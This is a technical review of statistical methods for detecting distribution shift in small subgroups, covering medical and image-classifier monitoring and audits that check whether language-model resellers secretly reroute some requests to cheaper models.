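With group labels, the monitor only has to count the photographs in each group. No other method could do much better, because only the proportions have changed. Without group labels, the monitor in the last row needs almost 80 times as many photographs, so each of its samples would have to be larger than the entire dataset of 202,599 photographs.

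The monitor could detect the doubling using a more distinctive feature, one on which blond men lay about 2.4 standard deviations from the average. This assumes that the training set is the reference sample and the 19,962 test photographs are the deployment batch.

Group labels are harder to obtain than the benchmarks suggest, because Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments define each group partly by the correct answer. Counting blond men, for example, requires knowing who is blond, which is what the classifier is supposed to predict. A monitor could use the classifier's predictions, but poor accuracy on a group can make its growth harder to detect. The standard classifier recognizes only 41.1% of blond men. The minimum of 6,700 assumes that it never labels a dark-haired man blond, and such mistakes would raise that number. If the classifier recognized 89.3% of blond men, as with Group DRO,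 the minimum would fall to about 3,100.

Spurious correlations create a further problem for tests that examine one feature at a time. Suppose the shares of waterbirds on land and landbirds on water each rise by one percentage point, while the shares of the two usual combinations each fall by one point. The overall shares of waterbirds and of land backgrounds stay the same. A monitor that checks bird type and background separately therefore cannot detect the change with any number of images, even though both difficult groups have grown.

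### Benchmarks that come closest to scoring both

No subpopulation-shift benchmark from 2025 or 2026 appears to report both a model's accuracy on a rare group and how often a monitor detects growth or change in that group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), for example, measures accuracy under localized drift. It changes the mix of species among the rare birds in Waterbirds, and worst-group accuracy drops notably for most methods. But the researchers already know which group has changed, so the experiment doesn't test whether a monitor would detect the change. Subgroup Agrawal, a synthetic benchmark covered in the next section, does test drift detectors.

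In the closest study, *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) test monitors on Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and 11 other datasets. They report each shift's effect on accuracy alongside the monitors' alarm rates, with batches of 128 inputs and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Their own monitor briefly retrains the last part of the model to contradict its original predictions on the new batch while staying correct on labeled reference cases. Doing both is usually easier when the batch differs from the reference cases, so the monitor raises an alarm when the loss on the reference cases is unusually low.

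With one of the two models tested, the monitor detected the shifts in Waterbirds and CivilComments 99% of the time. With the other, it detected the Waterbirds shift only 46% of the time. The monitor's setting for each dataset was chosen using examples of the shifted data, which a hospital would not have for an unexpected shift. The reported average performance was similar with a fixed setting.

Many of the other monitors responded to harmless changes. In a dataset on personal income, the shift increased the model's accuracy by 9.4 percentage points, yet 12 of the 15 comparison monitors raised an alarm every time. Nguyen and colleagues explain that accuracy changes only when the shift adds or removes cases the model gets wrong, while tests on the inputs also respond to changes among the cases it gets right.

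The study counts a shift as harmful only if it lowers overall accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points, so that monitors are rewarded for ignoring harmless shifts. The CelebA shift lowered accuracy by 4.5 points, so an alarm counted as a mistake. The same rule would reward a monitor for raising no alarm if blond men became twice as common, because overall accuracy would fall by only about half a point, even though the standard classifier misclassifies most of them.

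Nguyen and colleagues also varied the share of rare-group images in Waterbirds. Their monitor did no better than chance when nothing had changed, and it separated shifted from ordinary batches perfectly at the largest share. But a batch of 128 is too small to test shares near 1%. It would contain about one blond man on average before the doubling and two after. If a monitor given every photograph's group raised an alarm at four or more blond men, to keep false alarms below 5%, it would detect the doubling only about 18% of the time.

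## Monitoring each subgroup separately

Once the correct answers, or labels, arrive, an organization can track the model's accuracy instead of looking for changes in the inputs. A lender eventually learns who repaid, and an online advertiser learns almost at once who clicked. Labels also reveal changes that no test on the inputs can detect, such as a new threshold for treating a disease. But accuracy averaged over everyone barely changes when the model fails only on a rare group, and a test on pooled inputs has the same weakness. Tracking each subgroup separately avoids this problem, provided that someone knows which subgroups to track.

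### Drift in a random subgroup

*A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections* (Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues, 2024) measures how small a subgroup can be before standard detectors miss a change in it. The benchmark, Subgroup Agrawal, generates artificial loan applications with nine attributes, such as salary, age and zip code, and approves or rejects each one by a set rule. To create localized drift, the researchers define a subgroup by random ranges of a few attributes, chosen to cover a given share of applicants. A different rule gradually replaces the original for this subgroup, while the original still applies to everyone else.

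In each run, they trained a small decision tree on 10,000 applications and applied it to 200 batches of 1,000. Subgroup sizes ranged from 1% to 100%, with 100 runs per size. Half of the runs had no drift, and the other half had drift centered on the 100th batch. Four detectors monitored the tree's errors. DDM raises an alarm when the error rate rises significantly, and EDDM when errors come closer together. HDDM and FHDDM compare recent error rates with older ones, using a mathematical bound on how far an average is likely to stray by chance.

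All four detectors caught nearly every drift that affected about 10% of applicants or more. They missed many drifts in smaller subgroups, but their false-alarm rate hardly changed with subgroup size. DDM could handle somewhat smaller subgroups than the others, and EDDM needed larger ones. The researchers had tuned each detector on this same dataset, so poor settings don't explain the misses.

In one example, accuracy fell to zero in a subgroup that made up 2% of inputs, while overall accuracy dropped by about two percentage points. That overall drop could be hard to notice because it was spread over many batches, and chance alone moves the accuracy of a 1,000-case batch by about one point when overall accuracy is near 90%.

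The detectors also had enough labels. The first 50 batches and the last 50 each contain about 500 applicants from a 1% subgroup, enough to detect a fall in the subgroup's accuracy from 90% to 84%. The detectors missed such drifts because they averaged over all applicants. Some drifts may also have been mild, since two approval rules can produce the same decision for many applicants.

### Overall accuracy and subgroup accuracy

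In the hospital example, 1% of patients have a rare lung disease, and the classifier's accuracy on them falls from 90% to 50%. If accuracy on everyone else stays at 90%, overall accuracy falls to 89.6%. To compare accuracy between two periods, the hospital needs about

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

labeled cases per period, where p₁ and p₂ are the accuracies before and after. The factor 7.85 again assumes a two-sided test with α = 5% and 80% power. For overall accuracy, this gives

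7.85 × (0.090 + 0.093)/0.004² ≈ 90,000.

Within the subgroup, it gives

7.85 × (0.09 + 0.25)/0.4² ≈ 17.

The hospital has to see about 1,700 patients to get 17 with the disease. If it can identify those 17 from its records, it needs labels only for them.

The formula treats accuracy as normally distributed, which is unreliable for counts this small. Fisher's exact test avoids this by calculating the probability of the observed counts directly. With 17 cases per period, the test has only about 62% power. Reaching 80% takes about 25 cases, or 2,500 patients, which is still a small fraction of 90,000.

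Smaller changes take more data to detect, whether the hospital tracks subgroup accuracy or overall accuracy. For a fall from 90% to 80% in the same subgroup, the formula gives about 200 subgroup cases, which would take about 20,000 patients to collect. Detecting the same fall in overall accuracy would take about 1.4 million patients.

Certifying that a model is good enough for a subgroup also takes more data than noticing that its performance there has collapsed. In *Conformance as a Distribution*, deVadoss (2026) considers a rule that a system may fail in at most 5% of cases. In his example, a subgroup makes up 1% of cases, and the system fails in 15% of those and 2% of all others. The system passes an audit of 400 random cases 85% of the time and an audit of 1,600 almost every time. The larger audit is no better at finding the problem because it measures the average failure rate more precisely,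 and that average is below 5%. To have an 80% chance of certifying an acceptable subgroup, the auditor needs 312 cases from it. A random audit would have to include 31,200 cases to collect them.

### The price of monitoring many subgroups

A hospital that doesn't know which subgroup will change has to monitor many of them. With 100 subgroups and α = 5% for each, it would get about five false alarms per period if nothing had changed. The Bonferroni correction lowers α to 0.05% for each subgroup. This raises the cutoff for an alarm from 1.96 to 3.48 standard errors, and the number of cases needed in the affected subgroup from 17 to about 40. With an exact test, the number of cases needed rises from about 25 to about 50.

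The number of possible subgroups grows exponentially with the number of attributes. If every attribute is a yes-or-no question, a subgroup's definition can, for each one, require "yes," require "no," or ignore the question. That makes 3^d − 1 subgroups for d attributes, which is 59,048 for 10 attributes and about 3.5 billion for 20.

The number of cases needed grows far more slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of subgroups. The table applies the formula to the same fall from 90% to 50%. Its third row uses the number of subgroups in a real dataset discussed below. All the figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the normal approximation.

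| Subgroups monitored | Cutoff in standard errors | Cases per period in the affected subgroup | Patients per period if the subgroup is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 17 | 1,700 |
| 100 | 3.48 | 40 | 4,000 |
| 192,099 | 5.15 | 77 | 7,700 |
| 3.5 billion | 6.75 | 123 | 12,300 |

Even the last row requires far fewer than the 90,000 patients needed to detect the change in overall accuracy. The bigger problem is that subgroups defined in detail contain very few people. Ten independent questions that each split patients in half define subgroups of about 0.1% of patients, and collecting a given number of cases from one of these takes ten times as many patients as from a 1% subgroup.

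The choice of comparison also affects the number of tests. Comparing each of 100 subgroups with every other would take 4,950 tests. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for analyzing model performance, instead compares each subgroup with a complementary group, which takes one test per subgroup. It then applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which uses the usual strict threshold for the smallest p-value and slightly looser ones for the rest. A hospital looking for drift also needs only one test per subgroup if it compares each subgroup with its own past data.

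### Searching combinations of recorded attributes

The most direct way to search is to list every subgroup of reasonable size and test each one. *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues, 2024) presents DriftInspector, a tool that does this in four steps.

1. It describes each case by simple attributes, such as "female," "under 36" and "works in the private sector."
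2. It lists every combination of attributes that covers at least a chosen share of the training data, 1% in the experiments. A combination can be common only if all its parts are common, so the search can skip most of the rare ones.
3. For each subgroup, it compares accuracy in a reference window with accuracy in a recent window and divides the difference by its standard error. The result is called t.
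4. It raises an alarm if t exceeds 5 for any subgroup, and ranks the subgroups by t to show where the change is largest.

The second step produced 192,099 subgroups in Adult, a dataset of 48,842 people whose income bracket the model predicts. The tool calculates all their accuracies together by matrix multiplication, which is at least 100 times faster than running the next fastest detector on each subgroup. The researchers chose the cutoff of 5 because it worked well in their experiments. It is close to 5.15, the Bonferroni cutoff for 192,099 subgroups.

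The researchers then changed the correct answers in one randomly chosen subgroup at a time. DriftInspector missed 14.6% of these drifts, averaged over all subgroup sizes, and raised false alarms in 1.6% of runs without drift. DDM and ADWIN, which monitor overall accuracy, missed 25.3% and 45.4%. In a second experiment, the researchers blurred the photographs of one subgroup in CelebA. DriftInspector missed 1.8% of these drifts and raised no false alarms, while DDM missed 12.1%. The miss rates for small subgroups must be higher than these averages, which include easy cases where most of the data changed.

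Part of the difference between the two datasets probably comes from their size. A window in the Adult experiment holds about 4,070 people, of whom about 41 belong to a 1% subgroup. If the subgroup's accuracy fell from 90% to 50%, t would typically be about 4.3, just short of the cutoff. A window in the CelebA experiment includes about 170 photographs from a 1% subgroup, so the same fall in accuracy would raise t well above 5.

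The subgroup with the highest t is not always the one that changed. When the researchers blurred photographs of young people with wavy hair, big lips and lipstick, that subgroup ranked 17th. Many of the subgroups above it were narrower versions of the same group, such as those who also wore heavy makeup, so a person reading the list could easily work out what had happened. But these experiments only changed subgroups defined by recorded attributes, so they don't measure how well the tool works when the relevant attribute is missing.

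### Searching without testing every subgroup

Subset scanning looks for the single most unusual subgroup without examining them all. *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers* (2016) applies it to groups for which a classifier's predicted probabilities are too high or too low. The same method can look for a rise in errors. In the hospital example, the expected error rate p is 10%. If a subgroup has k errors in n cases, its score is the largest value, over all q, of

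k ln q − n ln(1 − p + qp).

The score compares the hypothesis that the odds of an error are as expected with the hypothesis that they are q times as high throughout the subgroup. A subgroup with 10 errors in 20 cases scores 10.2, while one with 4 errors in 20 scores 0.9.

The search starts from some subgroup and improves its definition one attribute at a time. If the attribute is "hospital ward" and there are 20 wards, more than a million sets of wards are possible. A property of the scoring function lets the search consider only 20 of them: the ward with the most unusual results, the two wards with the most unusual results, and so on up to all 20. *Post-discovery Analysis of Anomalous Subsets* (2021) explains that this property reduces the search from exponential to linear time, and lists earlier uses in disease surveillance and clinical trials. The search then moves to the next attribute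 and continues until the score stops improving. It may end at a subgroup that is not the best overall, so analysts usually repeat it from several starting points.

Some subgroup always has the highest score, even if nothing has changed. To judge whether that score is high enough for an alarm, the analyst simulates many datasets in which the expected error rates are correct and runs the whole search on each. The p-value is the share of simulations whose highest score is at least as high as the real one. This accounts for the search without a Bonferroni correction. However, searching more combinations still raises the score that chance can produce, so an affected subgroup needs a higher score to trigger an alarm.

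*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) introduces SHIFT, a framework that avoids most of the multiple testing by splitting the data. The analyst first chooses a minimum subgroup size and a minimum fall in performance that would matter. SHIFT uses one part of the data to train models that predict how likely an error is for each kind of case before and after the change. The cases whose predicted error rate has risen by more than the minimum become the candidate subgroup. SHIFT then tests this candidate on the remaining data, which had no role in choosing it, so the test needs no correction for the subgroups the search could have chosen.

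SHIFT tests separately for two possible causes: a change in the inputs and a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers. If it finds a harmful change, a second stage tests which variables could explain it.

In simulations with 8,000 cases from each of two populations, SHIFT detected a change in the answers within a subgroup 56% of the time, compared with 6% for MMD and 26% for another kernel test. It detected a change in the inputs 94% of the time, compared with 46% for MMD and 0% for the other test. The minimum subgroup size was 5%, so these figures don't apply to a 1% subgroup. Splitting 8,000 cases in half would leave only about 40 people from such a subgroup to learn from and 40 to test.

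The subgroups in the real examples were larger still. Singh and colleagues studied a model that predicts readmissions, after it was moved from one hospital to another. Accuracy fell by 6.1% overall and by 15.4% in a subgroup that made up 41.8% of patients. The second stage pointed to the number of emergency visits, and the researchers found that the two hospitals extracted this number from their records differently. After the researchers corrected this difference, the test for a harmful change in the inputs no longer raised an alarm.

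### Grouping similar inputs

Images and text often have few recorded attributes, but a clustering algorithm can divide them into groups of similar inputs. If labels are available, each cluster can have its own error monitor. In *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation*, Cabrera Martin, Trovati and colleagues (2026) ran a separate ADWIN detector on each cluster and retrained the model selectively when one raised an alarm. ADWIN keeps a window of recent errors and drops the older part when its average differs too much from the newer part's.

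The method reduced retraining effort by up to 75% with competitive accuracy, although constant retraining on recent data was often more accurate. The researchers also created the drift by altering clusters of inputs, which favors a detector that monitors clusters.

Clusters can reveal differences in accuracy that recorded attributes miss. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, studied a model that detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. They grouped 22,281 test images into 15 clusters, using the model's predictions and features from a separate image model. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the clusters, compared with 80% to 94% across groups defined by recorded attributes such as age, sex and the angle of the X-ray.

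The lowest figure comes from a cluster where the model predicted an enlarged heart for almost every image, so its accuracy was about the share of images that did show one. Many of these positive predictions were wrong, but the clustering does not show that they involve a particular type of patient. Other clusters remained unexplained even though the records included more than 80 attributes. In two clusters that both contained many medical devices, the model found 39% and 15% of the enlarged hearts, and nothing in the records explained the difference.

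Without labels, a hospital can only compare how many inputs fall in each region. *Concept Drift Detection via Equal Intensity k-means Space Partitioning* (2020) divides the reference inputs into clusters of roughly equal size and uses a chi-square test to check whether the counts have changed. If a subgroup is smaller than its cluster, the rest of the cluster dilutes any change in its size. For example, if a 1% subgroup doubles inside a cluster that holds 5% of inputs, the cluster's share rises only to about 6%. Detecting that rise takes about 8,800 inputs per sample even if the hospital tests only that cluster, compared with 2,300 if it could count the subgroup itself. If the subgroup's inputs change but stay within the same cluster, the count doesn't change.

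*One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) describes another detector, LDD-DIS, which gives every input its own region. It compares two time windows and calculates a drift score for each input from its nearest neighbors. If the neighbors of a patient's image include many more recent images than old ones, images of that kind have become more common. A neighborhood contains 10% of the data by default, so a 1% subgroup makes up at most a tenth of it. A smaller neighborhood would reduce this dilution, but its counts would vary more by chance.

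*Drift Localization using Conformal Predictions* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2026) explains why better groups don't fully solve the problem. A program that ignores time when it forms groups may put changed and unchanged inputs together. If it uses time to find better groups, it must test them on other inputs, which leaves few inputs per group.

Their own method trains a classifier to predict whether an image comes from before or after the change. It then marks an image as changed if the classifier can confidently rule out one of the two periods. The method uses images left out of training to decide what counts as confident, and it needs relatively few of them because it only has to calibrate one score.

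On a new benchmark in which only the direction of a fish's head changed, the decision-tree method did better than the alternatives. But 98 of the 500 images, about 20%, had changed. With smaller samples, no method did better than chance. Hinder and colleagues leave cases with few changed images to future work.

### Choosing which cases to label

When labeling every case would cost too much, a hospital can choose which cases to check. If it already suspects that the shift affects patients with the rare disease, it can label mostly those patients. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (Pyeon, Cacciarelli and Paynabar, 2025) proposes a method for when the affected group is unknown. The method uses some of its labels on inputs similar to those with large past errors and the rest on kinds of input it has not checked recently. Whether it raises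 an alarm depends partly on the average of the few largest errors, so accurate predictions on other inputs are less likely to hide the shift.

The method needed fewer labels than competing methods on synthetic data and electricity prices. Sampling based on past errors doesn't target a subgroup on which the model used to do well, so the method's broader checks have to find the first sign of a problem there. These checks can take a long time to reach a small subgroup. A later section covers a similar choice in oversampling rare conversations with a language model.

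### When the defining attribute is missing

Monitoring by subgroup is already common. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* reports that practitioners in four of seven sessions of a 2025 study tracked results separately for countries, customer groups or product categories. These categories come from existing records, and the subgroup that fails may not be among them, as with the missing chest drains in the X-ray data.

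A related attribute can still help if it is recorded. Suppose the records don't identify the lung disease, but all its patients attend a clinic that treats 10% of the hospital's patients. When accuracy on the disease falls from 90% to 50%, accuracy at the clinic falls from 90% to 86%. Detecting this drop takes about 1,030 labeled cases from the clinic, or 10,300 patients across the hospital. That is six times as many patients as we would need if the diagnosis were recorded, but about a ninth as many as we would need if we monitored only overall accuracy.

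Splitting the data by an attribute unrelated to the rare group makes the shift harder to detect. If the disease affects 1% of men and 1% of women, accuracy falls by 0.4 points in both groups. The hospital would then need about 90,000 labeled cases of each sex, and more after correcting for running two tests.

Many medical AI products lack basic information about subgroups. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of AI devices approved in the United States, in which fewer than 4% provided information on race or ethnicity and fewer than 19% on age groups. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, by Dolin, Li and colleagues, states that only 9% of registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment. It also lists finding the affected subgroups as an open challenge.

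### When the subgroup is too small

Some subgroups are too small for any result to trigger an alarm. With three cases per period, even a change from all correct to all wrong gives a two-sided p-value of 10% in Fisher's exact test. An alarm at α = 5% requires at least four cases per period, or eight if the hospital corrects for testing 100 subgroups. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates similar limits for tests of whether a model treats a group unfairly.

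Reliable detection takes far more cases than these minimums. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) planted a gap of 15 percentage points in subgroups of different sizes. Its test confirmed the gap in about 9% of runs for subgroups of five and about 95% for subgroups of 120. The paper recommends treating a subgroup without a significant result as unresolved rather than safe. An organization can then collect more data, combine related groups, or examine how the system reaches its decisions.

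*KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) makes the same point about audits of medical risk models. An audit that finds no problem may mean that there is none, that it examined the wrong features, or that the subgroup was too small, and its output looks the same in each case. The paper also notes that only patients who have a condition count toward the rate at which a model misses it. If a tenth of a 1% subgroup has the condition, collecting 17 relevant cases takes about 17,000 patients, rather than the 1,700 needed to collect 17 members of the subgroup.

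Roy and colleagues also monitored simulated patient groups over time. False alarms and missed changes depended much more on which patients happened to be in the simulated population than on the disease. An alarm threshold tuned on one population therefore did not transfer to another. A hospital would have to set thresholds with its own data.

### When the search costs more than it saves

Searching many subgroups is worthwhile only if the affected one is small. With 192,099 subgroups and a fall in accuracy from 90% to 50%, the search needs fewer labeled cases than a test of overall accuracy if the affected subgroup makes up less than about 14% of patients. Above that share, the stricter cutoff increases the number of labeled cases needed by more than splitting reduces it. This fits the experiments, in which detectors of overall accuracy already worked well from a share of about 10%.

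A search that learns its subgroups from the data also needs more cases. If it uses half the cases to choose a candidate subgroup and half to test it, the hospital needs twice as many cases for the same test, even when the candidate is exactly right. If only half of the candidate's members belong to the affected subgroup, the test needs roughly four times as many cases from the candidate group, just as it does when hospital records wrongly flag healthy patients.

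Identifying the affected group can take more data than detecting that something has changed. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) simulated a variable with five categories, two of which drifted. With 500 inputs per sample, its test clearly detected the drift but identified exactly the right categories only 61% of the time. That rate rose to 83% with 1,000 inputs and 98% with 5,000. A hospital may therefore have to respond to an alarm before it knows which patients are affected.

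A hospital can monitor overall accuracy and subgroups together by dividing its 5% false-alarm rate between them. If it reserves half for overall accuracy, that test needs about a fifth more cases than it would with the full 5%. Searching all 192,099 subgroups with the other half requires only about 4% more cases in each.

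## Audits of language-model services that reroute a share of requests

Companies that resell access to language models have a reason to send some requests to a cheaper model than the one they promised, because prices vary widely. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists September prices of $20 per million output tokens (words or parts of words) for Claude Opus 5.5 and $0.15 for gpt-oss-120b. Sending only one request in ten to the cheaper model would save a reseller less than sending them all, but customers would find the change much harder to notice.

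Some resellers seem to return different text from the official service. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran 42 audits of well-known models on eleven reseller platforms and found answers inconsistent with the official version in 12 of the audits. They could not determine whether the cause was a different model or something else, such as different settings.

These services are a cleaner test of the mixture model than hospitals. If a reseller picks the requests to reroute at random, its responses follow the mixture formula exactly. Researchers can mix responses from the promised model and the substitute in any proportion, so they know the true affected share. They can also collect as many responses as they can afford, whereas the image collections in earlier experiments were too small to study shares much below 10%.

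### Comparing whole responses

An auditor can collect responses from the reseller and from the promised model and compare the two sets with MMD. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried this with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and a version compressed to eight bits per weight. When the compressed model supplied 20% of the responses, the test's power fell to about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate.

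This is what the theory predicts for a substitute that closely resembles the original. At a 20% share, MMD² is only 4% as large as under full replacement. Classifiers that Cai and colleagues trained to recognize individual responses from the compressed model were right only about half the time. The experiment used a fixed batch size, so it doesn't show how many more responses the test would have needed. By the 1/ε² law, it would need about 25 times as many as for full replacement.

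### Random digits as a fingerprint

Different models are easier to tell apart than two versions of the same one, especially with well-chosen questions. IRIS, an audit that Zhang and colleagues published in July 2026, uses requests for random digits, coin flips or short random strings. These requests have no correct answer that two good models would share, and language models are bad at producing random output. A local copy of Qwen3-8B, asked for a random digit 120 times, gave the same digit every time. With little reasoning, gpt-oss-120b began its string of digits with 274 in 41% of trials, compared with the 0.1% expected by chance.

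To learn these habits, IRIS collects labeled responses from the promised model and from possible substitutes. It describes each response by up to 179 features, such as how often each symbol appears, which symbols follow one another and how long the runs are. A classifier estimates the probability that the promised model wrote the response. The score is the negative logarithm of this probability, so a response with a probability of 90% scores 0.1, and one with a probability of 1% scores 4.6. IRIS counts a response as a tell if it scores above a chosen threshold.

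IRIS sets the number of queries before it contacts the reseller. From the labeled responses, it estimates how often the promised model produces a tell, α₁, and how often the substitute does, q. If the reseller reroutes a share ε of requests, the rate of tells rises to

α₁ + ε(q − α₁).

For each type of request and each threshold, IRIS calculates the smallest number of queries at which a test that counts tells would reach the desired power. It then chooses the cheapest plan, so a customer knows what the audit will cost before it begins.

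Zhang and colleagues aimed for 90% power when 30% of requests were rerouted, which took 112 queries on average. Actual power averaged 73%, and only 18% of the model pairs reached the target. The researchers had estimated the tell rates for each plan from only about 33 responses, so many of those estimates were inaccurate.

### Results on 17 commercial models

Zhang and colleagues first measured how well the scores rank batches by finding the smallest batch size at which a partly rerouted batch had a higher average score than an honest one 95% of the time. For the median pair of models, this size was roughly 64 queries when 5% of requests were rerouted, 32 at 10%, 16 at 20% and 8 at 40%. Each of these batches contains about three rerouted responses on average, as the 1/ε law implies. Even a perfect score would need at least 45 queries at a 5% share, because smaller batches too often contain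 no rerouted responses and so look like honest ones.

Part of this performance came from the length and format of the responses, which a reseller could easily imitate. A separate test on six leading models, with these features removed, needed about 64 queries at a 10% share. The number of queries needed grew roughly as ε^(−1.4), between the two laws. Some pairs remained undetectable at shares of 5% to 10% even with 256 queries.

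An auditor also has to decide how high a score justifies an alarm, which a ranking leaves out. The main experiment included this decision. It paired each of the 17 models, as the promised model, with each of the other 16 as the substitute, and used 80 queries for each of the 272 pairs. The researchers excluded 54 pairs in which the substitute's tell rate was less than 15 percentage points above the promised model's. The table gives average power on the remaining 218. For the last column, they removed the substitute from the training data, which left 198 usable pairs.

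| Share of requests rerouted | Substitute in the training data | Substitute unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (false alarms) | 2% | 3% |
| 5% | 11% | 14% |
| 10% | 30% | 32% |
| 20% | 67% | 61% |
| 30% | 85% | 78% |
| 50% | 96% | 91% |

An auditor doesn't have to guess which model the reseller is using. The false-alarm rate averaged 1.7% but varied widely between pairs, reaching 56% for one pair. It was highest for pairs where a fresh sample from the promised model happened to contain no tells, so even a few tells from an honest reseller looked suspicious. A stricter test lowered the average false-alarm rate to 0.65%, but it also lowered power from 85% to 78% when 30% of requests were rerouted.

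The researchers also ran five live audits through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. IRIS flagged all four streams in which they had replaced 30% of the responses, and did not flag the unaltered one. For one of the four, whose substitute was not in the training data, the result was borderline at 80 queries and clear only at 160 or more.

### Why the 80-query audit follows the slower law

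At the threshold used in the main experiment, about 5% of honest responses count as tells, so 80 honest responses contain about four. If the honest rate is known exactly, an alarm at the 1% level requires at least ten tells. If 70% of the substitute's responses are tells, rerouting 5% of requests raises the expected number from 4 to 6.6. The audit then finds ten or more only about 12% of the time, close to the 11% in the table.

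Because the audit has to compare rates, the number of queries it needs grows as 1/ε², where ε is the share of requests rerouted. In this example, reaching 80% power takes about 140 queries when the service reroutes 10% of requests and about 520, nearly four times as many, when it reroutes 5%.

With a much higher threshold, a single telltale response could justify an alarm. Zhang and colleagues used about 3,000 responses per model to confirm that the number of queries needed then grows almost exactly as 1/ε for clearly different models. But setting such a threshold requires the large reference samples calculated earlier. With 1,000 reference responses, the false-alarm rate for one type of request was 9% to 14%, well above its target. The 80-query audit uses a threshold that can be set with far less data, but the number of queries it needs grows faster than 1/ε as ε shrinks.

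### Closely related models

Many of the 54 excluded pairs were closely related models, such as two sizes of Qwen3, or GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o mini. Related models may share training data and methods, and their random strings look alike. The substitute then produces tells hardly more often than the promised model, so q − α₁ is close to zero. In other pairs, the promised model's strings had no distinctive patterns, so few responses from any other model looked atypical of it. Five promised models accounted for 48 of the 54 pairs.

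When the reseller replaced every response, eight queries were usually enough to tell the 17 models apart. Many weak clues add up in that case, but replacing only 30% of responses dilutes them. A reseller could also plausibly substitute a smaller or older model from the same family, which costs less and writes in a similar style. If we count the excluded pairs as failures, the audit reliably detected a 30% share in only about half of the 272 pairs.

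IRIS did less well in tests by Fang and colleagues, who developed a competing audit. It raised false alarms on 4 of 16 honest services. When the team varied the instructions and settings, IRIS raised 6 false alarms in 30 honest trials and detected 48 of 60 full replacements. Some of the false alarms may have occurred because the team compared the number of tells with a nominal honest rate of 5%, while the 80-query audit measures that rate again on fresh responses.

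### Allowing for honest differences

Honest providers run the same model in different ways. They may add their own instructions or change the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses its words. An audit that compares a service with one fixed version of the model can mistake these differences for a substitution.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents an audit that allows for them. The four-step audit works on ordinary requests, but the auditor needs a copy of the promised model.

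1. The auditor runs the promised model on each response and measures how surprising the text is, given the probability the model assigns to each token. Subtracting the surprise expected of the model's own writing and dividing by the standard deviation gives a score that is typically near zero for genuine responses.
2. The auditor finds the single temperature at which the scores of the whole batch average out closest to zero. This removes most of the effect of honest settings, which tend to shift all responses together.
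3. The auditor counts the responses that still score above 3.
4. The count triggers an alarm if it exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the auditor simulates honest audits under 16 to 19 plausible configurations, finds the count that each exceeds at most 5% of the time, and takes the highest.

Like the quantile test and higher criticism, this method looks for a few extreme cases instead of a change in the average. Mei and colleagues tested it on 26 honest services for two models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, and no service had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. Without the second step, the threshold had to cover every plausible temperature at once, and power fell to zero in three of the four main settings. A version of MMD calibrated on the same honest configurations also had zero power when 10% of requests were rerouted.

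The table shows the power of *API-TAIL* when some responses came from a related model. Short responses had at most 30 tokens, and long ones had up to 400.

| Promised model and replies | Substitute | 10% share, 100 queries | 10%, 200 | 10%, 400 | 5%, 200 | 5%, 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, short | Qwen3.6-27B | 19% | 33% | 62% | 9% | 17% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, long | Qwen3.6-27B | 41% | 69% | 93% | 19% | 30% |
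| Gemma-4-31B, short | Gemma-4-26B | 56% | 89% | 100% | 29% | 51% |
| Gemma-4-31B, long | Gemma-4-26B | 98% | 100% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, long | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's platform | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When 10% of requests were rerouted and the audit used 200 queries, power ranged from 33% to 100% in the four main settings. Substitutes less closely related to the original model were easier to detect. Median power was 99% across all 16 combinations of substitute and setting.

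More queries helped about as much as the 1/ε² law predicts. In the first row, 400 queries at a 5% share gave almost the same power as 100 queries at 10%. The third row is similar, but in the second row four times as many queries did not make up for halving the share. For the long Gemma replies, however, 200 queries at 5% did nearly as well as 100 at 10%, which is closer to the 1/ε law.

The alarm threshold partly explains why small shares were so hard to detect. For short Qwen replies, honest configurations produced up to seven scores above 3 in 200 responses, so an alarm required eight. At a 5% share, only about ten of the 200 responses came from the substitute, and most of those would have had to score above 3 to trigger an alarm.

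In the last row, sending more queries did not improve detection. The same substitute was detectable through another provider, so something about how the developer's platform ran it must have made its responses look typical. If a substitute produces high scores no more often than some honest configuration does, the threshold rises with batch size as fast as the number of high scores, and the audit can't succeed with a batch of any size.

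An alarm also doesn't prove that the provider used another model. One provider, which the researchers had excluded from the 26, openly adds its own instructions. It triggered alarms in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% of audits with long ones.

### Requests that are not independent

The experiments so far reroute each request independently. A real service might switch models for a few minutes, for instance when it is busy. Zhang and colleagues simulated this for one pair of models, with 80 queries and 30% of requests rerouted. Power was 100% with independent rerouting, 97% when the service switched in blocks of about four requests, and 77% with blocks of about 16, which left only about five independent draws in the audit.

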